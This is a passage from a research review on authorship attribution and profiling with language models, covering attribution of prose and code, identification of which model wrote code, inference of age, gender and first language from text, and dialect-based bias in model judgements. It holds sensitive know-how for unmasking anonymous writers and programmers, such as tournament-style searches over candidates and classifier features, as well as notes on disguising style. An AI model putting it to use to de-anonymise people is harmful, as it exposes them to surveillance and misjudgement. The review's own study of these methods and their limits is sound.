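But friends share interests, jargon and reference points as well as turns of phrase. The model might also have learned only a few names from that part of the internet and output them for any text that sounds as if it came from there. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to test the model on outsiders' writing about the group's favourite subjects, and on the group's writing about subjects it rarely discusses.

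Claude made a different kind of error when it repeatedly attributed other people's writing to Kaj Sotala, a well-known writer. This can happen because, by Bayes' theorem, a name with high enough prior odds can be the best guess even when the evidence for it is weak.

This also affects how much a correct answer proves. Suppose a model answers "Piper" for 90% of Piper's columns. If it also answers "Piper" for 1% of similar columns by other people, that answer multiplies the odds that she wrote a given column by 90. If it does so for 60% of them, the answer multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Writers who test a model only on their own work don't measure how often it attributes other people's work to them.

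A model can favour certain answers even when fame plays no part. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, asked three small open models to attribute blog posts to candidates identified only by anonymous labels. The models gave most of their answers to a few of the labels. With 15 candidates, they were right 3–8% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. In separate tests with ten candidates and a writing sample from each, the best model was right 43% of the time.

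### Whether a model's explanation is evidence

Models rarely give style as their only reason for naming an author. *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing* describes a correct answer that Claude attributed to "style, themes, and specific concerns". Fable 5.2 recognised a new story by Joyce Carol Oates and gave "this particular pairing of syntax and subject matter" as the deciding factor. If these explanations were reliable, they would largely show how much of the recognition is style.

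Piper thinks that models make up their explanations afterwards. One reason Claude gave for attributing the film review to her was that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, famously love the 1942 comedy *To Be or Not to Be*. Piper doubts that they do.

Desai and colleagues found support for 96% of the checkable claims in models' explanations of who wrote ICML reviews. This seems to contradict her, but checkable claims are only a small part of what the explanations contain. The study collected 20,000 explanations from four models, none of them Fable 5.2. Most of the observations in the explanations describe the review or speculate about the reviewer. Only 8,448 claims, fewer than one for every two explanations, were about facts that someone could look up. Gemini 4 Argon checked about two thirds of these claims, and it had written some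 of the explanations itself.

A model can easily make true claims about a researcher who did not write the review. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced about a quarter of the 8,448 claims but named the right reviewer for only 5% of the ICML reviews. If it also produced a quarter of the claims that Argon checked, most of its claims must have been true, because there were too few unsupported claims overall to make up most of DeepSeek's share.

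Agreement between models also doesn't show that their explanations give the real cause of the recognition. Argon and Opus 5.5 usually cited the same evidence for the same text, though they agreed less on which piece was decisive. But two people who made up reasons afterwards might also pick out the same striking features.

Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned earlier research or technical reasoning, and less often when it described the format of the review (a correlation of −0.36). The model may be using the content to identify the author. Or it may recognise the author first and then mention that person's research, and describe the format only when it has recognised no one.

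We can test whether a feature that a model cites affects its answer by changing the feature and asking again. Desai and colleagues did this in a related task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. In about one in ten of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed it was older than modern AI. The researchers took 190 documents that contained dates and changed every year to 2026. At most four of Opus 5.5's 190 verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, and at most four on who came up with the ideas, no more than when the researchers reran the same prompt. The original dates were real and the argument from them was reasonable, but they made almost no difference to the model's answers. DeepSeek, by contrast, changed its verdict on who came up with the ideas for 30 of the documents.

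## Recognising programmers from their code

Content is easier to hold fixed in code than in prose, because hundreds of people can write programs for the same task. But code leaves less room for personal habits, because every program has to follow the rules of its language and many teams impose a common style.

### Layout, wording and structure

Suppose a library wants to count its overdue loans. It has a list of how many days each book has been out, and a limit. One programmer writes:

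```python
def count_late(days, limit):
    # count loans past the limit
    total = 0
    for d in days:
        if d > limit:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Another writes:

```python
def count_late(a,n):
  return sum(1 for x in a if x>n)
```

Both functions return the same count, but their styles differ in three layers.

Layout covers spacing, indentation, blank lines and, in many languages, where the brackets go. The first programmer indents by four spaces and puts spaces around operators, while the second indents by two and omits the spaces around operators. An automatic formatter would remove these differences.

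Wording covers names and comments. The first programmer used the names `days` and `limit` and explained the function in a comment, while the second used single-letter names and did not explain the function.

Structure is the way a programmer breaks a computation into steps. The first programmer sets a counter to zero, loops through the list and adds one for each late book. The second does everything in a single expression. The difference shows up in the syntax tree, Python's tree of operations. Here is the path from the top of each tree down to the comparison with the limit:

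```
first:   function > loop > if > comparison
second:  function > return > call to sum > generator > comparison
```

Renaming every variable and deleting the comments would not change the paths through a program's syntax tree. A researcher can count pairs of neighbouring steps on these paths, such as an "if" directly inside a loop, much as Mosteller and Wallace counted the word "upon".

### Classifiers trained on known programmers

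Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, showed how well this works. They used C++ programs from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems. From nine solutions by each of 250 programmers, they extracted about 120,000 features, including the share of tabs in a file, the frequency of each word and the frequency of each pair of neighbouring steps in the syntax tree. They kept only the features that reduced the uncertainty about who wrote a file:

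information gain = H(author) − H(author | feature)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. With 250 equally likely programmers, it is about 8 bits, and learning whether the programmer has a habit that exactly half of them share would reduce it by 1 bit. Of the 928 most important features, 44% came from the syntax tree, 1% came from layout, and most of the rest were word counts.

Their classifier was a random forest of 300 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a file's features and votes for one programmer, and the forest picks the one with the most votes. When all 250 programmers had solved the same nine problems, the forest named the right one 95% of the time. The features chosen on that 2014 data gave 97% accuracy on 250 contestants from 2012. With 1,600 programmers from several years, accuracy was still about 93%, whereas the largest earlier experiments had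 covered 46 programmers and reached 67%. The 1,600 programmers had not all solved the same problems, so this test controlled less well for content. Among 250 programmers, mixing problems in this way raised accuracy to 98%.

In a smaller test with 62 programmers, accuracy was 98% with all features, 96% with the syntax-tree features alone and 89% without them. The syntax-tree features reflect the names the programmer chose as well as the code's structure, because those names are at the ends of the tree's branches. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015), Caliskan and six colleagues went on to identify programmers from compiled programs, which contain no comments or layout and usually no variable names.

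Contest code may be unusually easy to attribute. In *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, Yemets and Horváth (2026) trained CodeBERT, a small language model for code, on contest programs and then did the same with students' coursework. In both cases, they tested it on tasks for which the training data included no solution by the same author.

| Programs | Candidates | Right name | Chance |
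|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, most active entrants | 1,000 | 70.7% | 0.10% |
| Contest, ten solutions per person | 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.10% |
| Coursework, set exercises | 690 | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| Coursework, open projects | 812 | 0.06% | 0.12% |

Part of the gap comes from how much code the model has from each person. But when Yemets and Horváth compared contest and coursework collections of the same size, using a different model and 100 authors, accuracy was still 95% on the contest code and 18% on the coursework. They suggest that students write short programs from shared templates and have not yet developed stable habits, which fits Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' finding that stronger programmers are easier to identify. Some students also copy, so the name on a submission may be wrong. Contest entrants often reuse their own routines for reading input and printing results, and a classifier could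 recognise those routines without learning subtler features of a person's style.

In a companion benchmark using coursework from a Python course, the best model picked the right student out of 500 37% of the time. That is far above chance, but such a match would be poor evidence in a cheating case.

Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, found a similar drop outside the usual test collections. They trained seven language models for code on six collections. The models averaged 96% accuracy on the five collections from Code Jam and the code-hosting site GitHub, but 67% on the sixth, which contained solutions by 198 users of LeetCode, a site where people practise short programming problems. The best model reached 74% on the LeetCode solutions.

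Many of the errors involved short programs. The best model was right for half of the LeetCode solutions of up to 50 tokens (the words, symbols and word fragments that a model reads) and for 82% of those between 501 and 1,000. Other errors arose because programmers had settled on the same solution. For example, most C++ users choose the same fast method to check whether a number is a power of two, so there is little room for style.

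Dipongkor and colleagues also use convergence to explain why the models averaged 64% on C++ and 94% on C#, although they had far more C++ to learn from. A simpler explanation is that 142 of the users had submitted C++ and only four had submitted C#, so a model that recognises the language as C# can rule out nearly all of them.

### Asking a language model to compare programs

All of these classifiers must be trained on labelled examples of each candidate's code. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) instead asked general-purpose language models to recognise programmers from their code. The best of the eight models they tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

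In the simplest test, a model saw two C++ contest programs for different problems and had to say whether one person wrote both. It received no examples of how to do this, a set-up known as zero-shot. Half of the 200 pairs had the same author. Accuracy alone can mislead here, because a model that gives the same answer every time gets half of the pairs right. Llama 2 7B did almost exactly that, calling nearly every pair a match. Choi and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

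MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of same-author and different-author pairs that the model judged correctly. FP is the number of different-author pairs it called a match, and FN is the number of same-author pairs it missed. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing and −1 means every answer is wrong.

With a prompt that told it to consider layout, wording and syntax, GPT-4o recognised 79 of the 100 same-author pairs and 98 of the 100 different-author pairs:

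(79 × 98 − 2 × 21) / √(81 × 100 × 100 × 119) ≈ 0.78

Gemini also scored 0.78, but it wrongly matched 10 of the different-author pairs, compared with GPT-4o's 2. An investigator who compared an anonymous program with the code of 500 programmers who hadn't written it would get about 10 false matches at GPT-4o's rate and about 50 at Gemini's. GPT-4o had a higher MCC on Java programs, 0.84. However, the contest programs had been public since 2017, so the models may have seen them in training.

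Disguising a programmer's style worked fairly well against both models. GPT-4o recognised 79 to 94 of the 100 same-author pairs when the files were unaltered. After a program rewrote one file in each pair to imitate another programmer, GPT-4o recognised 19 to 56, depending on the prompt and the rewriting method.

To search among hundreds of programmers, Choi and colleagues ran a tournament:

1. They split 500 C++ programmers into 42 groups of at most 12.
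2. For each group, they showed the model the anonymous file and one known file by each programmer, and asked whose style was most similar.
3. The 42 winners went into new groups, which produced 4 winners and then 1.

The study used files that programmers had added to GitHub between May and October 2024, which the models were unlikely to have trained on. The table shows how often the true author remained among the candidates, across 300 anonymous files per language.

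| Model and language | Candidates | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, C++ | 500 | 91% | 77% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, C++ | 500 | 92% | 79% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, Java | 686 | 93% | 80% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Java | 686 | 87% | 64% | 50% |

The method identified the author from a single known file in about two thirds of cases, far above the roughly 0.2% expected from random guessing. It cost about $1.60 per anonymous file. But the study describes no rule to prevent the anonymous and known files from coming from the same project. Such files often share libraries, names and subject matter, so some of the success may come from content rather than style.

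The tournament also produces a winner even if the true author is not among the candidates. In a smaller test, the models could answer that none of the candidates matched. Given one known file from each of three Java programmers, GPT-4o still picked one of the three in 86 of the 100 cases where the true author was not among them.

### Naming a programmer without a list

In each of these experiments, the system has either a list of known programmers or a second program to compare. No published study seems to have asked a model who wrote a single piece of code without giving it any candidates. Desai and colleagues did this only for prose, and their high success rate in a C++ forum was for comments about programming, not programs.

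The results for prose might carry over to code, since many programmers have published far more code than most people have published prose, and a model may have trained on much of it. But source files often have no byline, and several people may have edited the same file, so a model has fewer chances to connect a coding style with a name. A model could also give the right name without recognising the programmer's style, by recognising that a file belongs to a well-known project and naming the lead developer. A fair test would use unpublished programs unrelated to their authors' public projects.

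### Code written by AI

A programmer who asks an AI model for a function gets the model's names, comments and structure. Mikros notes that AI-written text often lacks the personal irregularities that attribution depends on, and that investigators can no longer assume a document has a single, unaided human author. The same problems apply to code, where programmers who rely on the same model will probably be harder to tell apart, and the work of one who switches models may be mistaken for that of two people. None of the studies discussed here measures how much AI assistance lowers the accuracy of attribution.

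There is good evidence that AI models have their own coding styles. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) collected 32,000 C programs from eight models and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each one. It was 97.6% accurate at telling GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, and 95.4% accurate at choosing among five models from different companies. Comments were the strongest clue. For example, in a program that only prints one sentence, GPT-4o added a comment explaining the print command, while GPT-4.1 added none. Removing comments lowered a different classifier's accuracy on the five models from 92.7% to 85.5%.

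These figures may be somewhat too high, because the tasks came from only 300 templates and the researchers kept near-identical programs, so a test program could closely resemble one by the same model in the training data. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) tries to reduce the influence of content by training a network to separate what a program does from the style of the model that wrote it, across four models and four programming languages. Identifying the exact model becomes impractical as the number of models grows, so *AICD Bench* (2026) only requires identifying the family of models that produced the code.

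Asking a language model which model wrote a program works much less well than training a classifier to tell. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 and four other models could recognise their own code. When shown one program at a time, the models scored 49–58%, where guessing would score 50%. When shown two programs, they mostly picked the longer and better documented one as their own. GPT-5 writes long programs and correctly picked its own over Grok 4 Fast's 82% of the time, but always choosing the longer program would have been right 97.5% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked its own program over GPT-5's only 31.5% of the time.

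Barkhordar and Thapa then standardised the layout, removed the comments and replaced the variable names with neutral ones. After these changes, ten of the twelve results they rechecked were no better than chance. A trained classifier could still tell most pairs of models apart, so the code still contained evidence of its source that the language models weren't using. Choi and colleagues did not compare GPT-4o with simple rules based on length or comments, so such cues may also explain some of its success with human programmers.

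## Guessing a writer's group or skill

Author profiling doesn't require a model to have seen the person's writing, so it can work on the inactive and unpublished writers whom Fable 5.2 could almost never name. A model trained on English written by many Hindi speakers may recognise the same habits in an email from a Hindi speaker who has never published anything.

### Clues in Reddit posts

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess eight personal attributes, including age, sex, location and income. The best model, GPT-4, was right 85.5% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%).

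The researchers used their own judgements as the correct answers. They read the comments, could see which subreddit each one came from, and labelled the sex of only 311 of the 520 users. The accuracy figures therefore cover only people whose traits a human reader could infer from their posts.

Many of the clues came from content rather than style. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 guesses Melbourne because drivers there use that manoeuvre. A mention of a local drink is the same kind of clue, and rewording the sentence would not hide it. When the researchers used a commercial tool to remove places, names, dates and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The remaining clues included regional slang, which is part of style, and indirect references that the tool had missed, so the 55% can't be attributed to style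 alone.

### Guessing from a question alone

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when a text contains almost no evidence about its writer. They chose 212 everyday questions, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", that contained no names, pronouns or cultural references. They then asked 18 models whether the writer was male or female, Black or White, and urban or rural, and whether the writer's income and education were low or high.

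GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost never did. Most models' guesses leaned towards male, White, urban, high-income and highly educated people. GPT-4.1 Mini answered "male" for 157 questions and "female" for 53, but Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed "female" more often, 82 times to 57. The models' stated reasons were mostly about the question's topic. One model attributed a question about preparing for a cruise to a woman, on the assumption that women plan their holidays further ahead.

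The prompt told the models to choose the best option and did not offer "unknown". When Panda and colleagues added that option and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared. The audit therefore shows how readily models guess when told to choose, not how often they guess in ordinary conversation. A model could also form a guess without stating it, and researchers look for such guesses by probing the model's internal activity.

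The researchers also compared GPT-4.1 Mini's ordinary answers with those it gave when the prompt specified a man or a woman. For the 157 questions it had attributed to men, its ordinary answers were slightly closer on average to the answers for a man (a distance of 0.93) than to those for a woman (0.96). The model may have learned its usual answers from texts in which mostly men asked about the subject, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the guess shaped the answer.

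### Why the size of the group matters

Nobody recorded who wrote the questions in DAIQ, so the audit can't measure accuracy. Even if it could, a model that always answered "urban" would often be right without learning anything about the writer, because in many countries most people live in towns and cities.

The opposite problem arises with small groups. Suppose that 10% of the writers on a forum belong to some group, and that a test is 80% accurate in both directions: it flags 80% of members and clears 80% of everyone else. Among 1,000 writers, it correctly flags 80 of the 100 members. It also wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 260 flagged writers belong to the group, or about 31%. In the form of Bayes' theorem used for *The Federalist*:

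odds after the test = (10 / 90) × (80 / 20) = 4 / 9

If half of the writers belonged to the group, 80% of the flags would be right. Most studies of profiling use samples with groups of equal size, so the accuracy they report can be much higher than the share of correct flags for a small group in real use.

### First language

Language models are very good at guessing a learner's first language. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, on English essays by native speakers of nine other languages. The model guessed correctly for 96% of 900 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam, and 92% of 450 essays from a website for learners. The essays were split evenly among the nine languages, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

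Like Miralles-González and colleagues, the researchers measured how probable the model found each text instead of asking it for an answer. They placed each essay after a sentence stating that its writer was an English learner with a particular first language:

score(language) = Σ log P(next word | stated language, earlier words)

They repeated this for all nine languages and picked the highest score. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If the Turkish score is 2 higher than the Spanish score, the essay is about e² (7.4) times as probable under "Turkish" as under "Spanish". Picking the highest score assumes the languages are equally common, which suits this test. On a forum with 20 Spanish-speaking learners for every Turkish-speaking one, the same essay would more likely come from a Spanish speaker.

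The TOEFL essays may have been in Llama's training data, but the website's essays were not public when Meta released the model. Before the test, Uluslu and colleagues masked names, places, nationalities and non-English words. Accuracy rose quickly as they increased the length of the text from 50 to 150 words.

That masking was important. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) added a false signature to essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers. An essay by an Italian might end with a Spanish name and an address in Madrid. Even though they told Llama 3.3 70B to ignore such clues, its F1 score for identifying the writer's first language fell from 96.5% to 24.6%, about the level of guessing. Redacting names and places restored it to 95.6%. Redaction didn't help when the false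 clue was a stereotype, such as a remark about drinking espresso at the bar, and the score stayed at 28.3%. The model relied on content when content and style conflicted.

### Gender, age and education

The evidence on gender is much weaker. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trained classifiers on texts by people whose traits were known from other records. On 710 texts, the classifiers predicted gender with an average F1 score of 0.69, against 0.50 for random guessing. Women are about half of the general population, so the base rate is less of a problem here than for a small group. GPT-4's 97.8% on Reddit is far higher, but it could use what each user said in their comments, and people often mention a husband or a pregnancy.

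The newest test of how well leading models guess age is also the smallest. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and had them match each answer to its writer, described as a boy of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. Random matching would be right a third of the time. In a separate test, the models had to estimate the 17-year-old's age without any options, and an estimate within three years counted as correct.

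| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Correct estimate of the 17-year-old's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

The 17-year-old wrote formally, said happiness can be interpreted in many ways and was unsure whether he was happy. DeepSeek attributed his answer to one of the adults 90% of the time. The 45-year-old wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. Lee chose these answers because they run against the stereotype that formal, hedged writing comes from older people. The results show that some models rely on that stereotype, but repeated runs on three texts can't show how often models misjudge age in general. In the larger study by Sourati and colleagues, the classifiers scored 0.35 on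 age group, compared with 0.24 for random guessing.

Researchers have studied education less, and GPT-4's result from 2023 is still the main figure. It gave the right level for 67.8% of the Reddit users whose education Staab and colleagues felt reasonably sure of. How good this is depends on the mix of levels among those users. If 60% of them had a degree, always answering "degree" would score 60%. The DAIQ results also call for caution, because many models answered "high" for education even when they declined to guess gender or race. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, guessed the writer's education for more than 95% of the questions.

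### Gender and skill from code

Much less is known about profiling programmers, and most of the evidence predates current models. No published study seems to have measured how accurately a leading 2026 language model can guess a programmer's gender or skill from code style.

*Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Brooke that found differences in coding style between men, women and programmers of other genders. Average differences between groups may be too small to classify individuals. Janzen and colleagues' own experiment used people's requests to chatbots for help with code, not the code itself. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 536 requests by 15 men and 13 women. It guessed the gender of people it had not trained on with 60% accuracy, compared with 45% for always guessing the more common gender in the training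 data.

The classifier was right on 62% of 79 requests from a second group, but always answering "man" would have been right on 58%. Some of its clues were also content rather than style, such as "thanks" and "please", which pointed to women, and "hashtags", which pointed to men. Janzen and colleagues put women's share of developers worldwide at 23% in 2023. At that share, a classifier that was 60% accurate for both sexes would be wrong about more than two-thirds of the developers it labelled as women.

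Yasir and Kabir (2022), in *Exploring the Impact of Code Style in Identifying Good Programmers*, used C++ programs from Google Code Jam and defined good programmers as those who reached the contest's third round. They measured 30 features, including tab use, line length, number of comments and depth of nested loops. The programs fell into four clusters, which differed mainly in whether the programmer indented with tabs or spaces and put opening brackets on a new line. Good programmers were spread almost evenly among the clusters.

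Classifiers that combined all the features did somewhat better. The best one ranked a good programmer above one of the others about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It found 65% of the good programmers but also flagged about 36% of the rest. In 2016, 296 of 11,401 entrants (2.6%) reached the third round. If the classifier did equally well on all of them, fewer than 5% of the people it flagged would be good programmers by this definition, so an employer who used such a test to screen applicants would mostly be selecting them for their formatting.

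### Writing that AI has edited

People who let AI polish their writing become harder to profile. In the study by Sourati and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, three older language models rewrote texts while largely keeping their meaning. The classifiers' scores for guessing six kinds of traits, including personality and political affiliation, then fell by an average of about six percentage points. The score for gender fell from 0.69 to 0.62, still well above chance, and the score for age group fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 expected from guessing.

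Women's greater use of social words remained after rewriting, while the link between age and words about the future largely disappeared. When the classifiers mislabelled rewritten text, they more often labelled the writer as older, male or Democrat. These results don't show how much information the rewriting destroyed, because the researchers had trained the classifiers on unedited text. A classifier trained on rewritten text might find clues that these ones missed.

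How well a model can guess a writer's first language depends a great deal on how much the text has been edited. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess the first language of the writers of 450 learner essays after different kinds of editing. With nine equally common languages, random guessing would again be right about 11% of the time. The table includes a phrase from an essay by a Hindi speaker.

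| Version | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "searches the way how to learn english" | 88.9% |
| Minimal correction by a person | "searches for the way to learn English" | 85.1% |
| Correction by GPT-4o mini | "searches for ways to learn English" | 64.9% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | "seeks ways to improve their skills" | 28.7% |

Correcting only the errors in a text does little to hide the writer's first language, because unusual phrasing remains. GPT-4o still identified the first language correctly for 48% of the paraphrased essays by Spanish speakers, but this may be partly because it often defaulted to "Spanish" in uncertain cases.

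First languages were becoming harder to detect in published research before chatbots arrived. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained Qwen3 14B to sort abstracts of papers on language processing into eight equal-sized first-language groups, including British and American English. Its accuracy was 72.8% on papers up to 2015 and 63.3% on papers from 2023 to 2025, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The labels are estimates based on authors' names and workplaces, and an abstract's topic, such as Japanese grammar, can also hint at the writer's first language. Most of the decline came between the first period and 2016–2022, when machine translation was improving rapidly. The drop after 2022 was too small to distinguish from chance variation.

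## Answers that change with the user's dialect or wording

A model that can guess a writer's first language or gender may still give everyone the same answer. To test this, researchers have to vary how a message is written while keeping its meaning the same. Sociolinguists, who study language in society, solved a similar problem with human listeners long before language models existed.

### The matched-guise test

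Around 1960, Wallace Lambert and colleagues at McGill University in Montreal played people recordings in French and English and asked them to judge each speaker's intelligence, kindness and other traits. The listeners didn't know that the same bilingual person had made both recordings. Because the speaker was the same, differences in the ratings in this "matched-guise test" reflected attitudes to the languages.

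Similar experiments can measure how dialect affects decisions. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a 1999 experiment in which one speaker phoned the same landlords in Standard American English, African American English and Chicano English. In mostly White areas, the speaker got far fewer appointments when using African American English or Chicano English.

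The test has weaknesses. Few people sound equally natural in two dialects, and listeners who hear the same message twice may pay more attention than usual to its language.

### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test to language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured how probable the model found adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" as the next word. They then compared the two dialects:

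association = average of log [P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | Standard American English)]

A positive score means that the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English. The prompts never mention race.

The study covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These three were also among the five adjectives that American participants most often chose for African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. On a scale from −2 to 2, the models' top adjectives were even less favourable than those from 1933.

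The researchers then asked the models to match the writers to occupations. The jobs with the weakest links to African American English, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly require a degree. The strongest links were with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and with jobs in music and entertainment. Across occupations, the strength of the link accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

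In two imaginary trials, the defendant's tweet was the only evidence. When the charge was an unspecified crime, the models convicted the defendant 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in Standard American English. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English.

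These figures come mostly from models that were already old in 2024. The conviction rates come from 48 combinations of model version, prompt and type of text, of which 24 involved GPT-2 and only 12 involved GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The figures also combine the translated pairs with a second set of tweets that differ in meaning as well as dialect, so content may explain part of the gap. Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave broadly consistent results.

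When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the answers were much more favourable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives when the prompt named the group and only negative ones when it merely used the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues call stereotypes about a named group overt and those triggered by dialect alone covert.

Training with human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model towards better answers, seems to have widened this gap. The top overt adjectives had an average favourability of 0.22 for GPT-3, which had no such training, and 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The favourability of the covert adjectives hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Larger models also had weaker overt prejudice but stronger covert prejudice. A developer who tested only a model's descriptions of named groups could wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

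### Later tests of dialect

German dialects produce a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with versions in standard German. They showed ten models both versions as the work of different writers. The models had to write a short profile of each writer and decide, for example, which writer should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers.

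A score of 1 means the model always makes the stereotypical choice, −1 means it always makes the opposite choice, and 0 means it makes each equally often. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on education, so it matched the dialect writer with the job associated with less education more than 95% of the time. This effect is very large, but the model had to distinguish between two writers with almost no information besides their dialect.

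To test whether models simply treat dialect as bad spelling, Bui and colleagues made random changes to about half of the words in the standard German passages. The models still linked every negative trait more strongly with dialect than with the altered passages, though the difference was not significant for every model. Hofmann and colleagues likewise found that neither typing errors nor a general dislike of dialects could adequately explain their results.

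Abdullah and Orji found much smaller effects in ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They asked the models how a landlord, neighbour or prospective flatmate might describe the writer of a tweet. The tweets were in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in formal settings in Nigeria. Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more probable after tweets in African American English than after those in Standard American English, and about 13% more probable after those in Pidgin. They were less probable after tweets in Nigerian Standard English, so the models don't treat every non-American variety as worse.

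As a baseline, the researchers replaced the tweets with trivial facts, such as that the person likes red or blue. Changing the dialect moved the probabilities only 1.03 to 1.51 times as much as changing such a fact. The size of the shifts is therefore weaker evidence of prejudice than their direction, because all ten models linked African American English with negative adjectives for a flatmate, and nine did so for a neighbour.

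Pidgin made both adjectives in some opposite pairs more probable. For a flatmate, "loud" and "quiet" rose by almost the same amount, and for a tenant, "reliable" rose more than "unreliable". This looks more like a model handling unfamiliar text badly than like a stereotype. Some dialects are rare in training data. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove so much of it.

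### Answers after real conversations

In most of these tests, a model describes or judges a stranger. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested the answers users themselves might get. They used real conversations instead of text rewritten in a dialect. Their source, PRISM, contains 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. The participants had reported their age, gender, ethnicity, religion and other details.

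Kearney and colleagues paired each conversation with each of more than 500 new questions, presenting the question as the user's next message. One question was whether someone who has had a headache for two days should go to the doctor. Another was what salary to request, given a job offer and the applicant's qualifications. The model had to answer with yes, no or a single number. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured the probability of each answer.

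In tests, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 both gave answers that varied with the user's identity in all five areas, even though the right answers did not depend on it.

| Area | Questions | Consistent differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 102 | Both models tended to advise Black, Asian and Hispanic users to seek care more often than White users, and users of mixed ethnicity less often. Qwen3 advised non-binary users to seek care less often than men. |
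| Legal rights | 100 | Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users favourable answers more often than men. Qwen3 gave them to Black users more often than to White users, and to users of mixed ethnicity less often. |
| Government benefits | 100 | Both models told women and non-binary users that they were eligible less often than men. |
| Politically charged facts | 132 | Both models gave liberal answers more often to women and non-binary users than to men, and to Hispanic users than to White users. They gave conservative answers more often to Black users than to White users. |
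| Salary | 100 | Both models suggested lower salaries to non-White users than to White users. Compared with men, Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women, and Qwen3 to non-binary users. |

Older users were also less likely to get advice to see a doctor, and the models suggested lower salaries to them.

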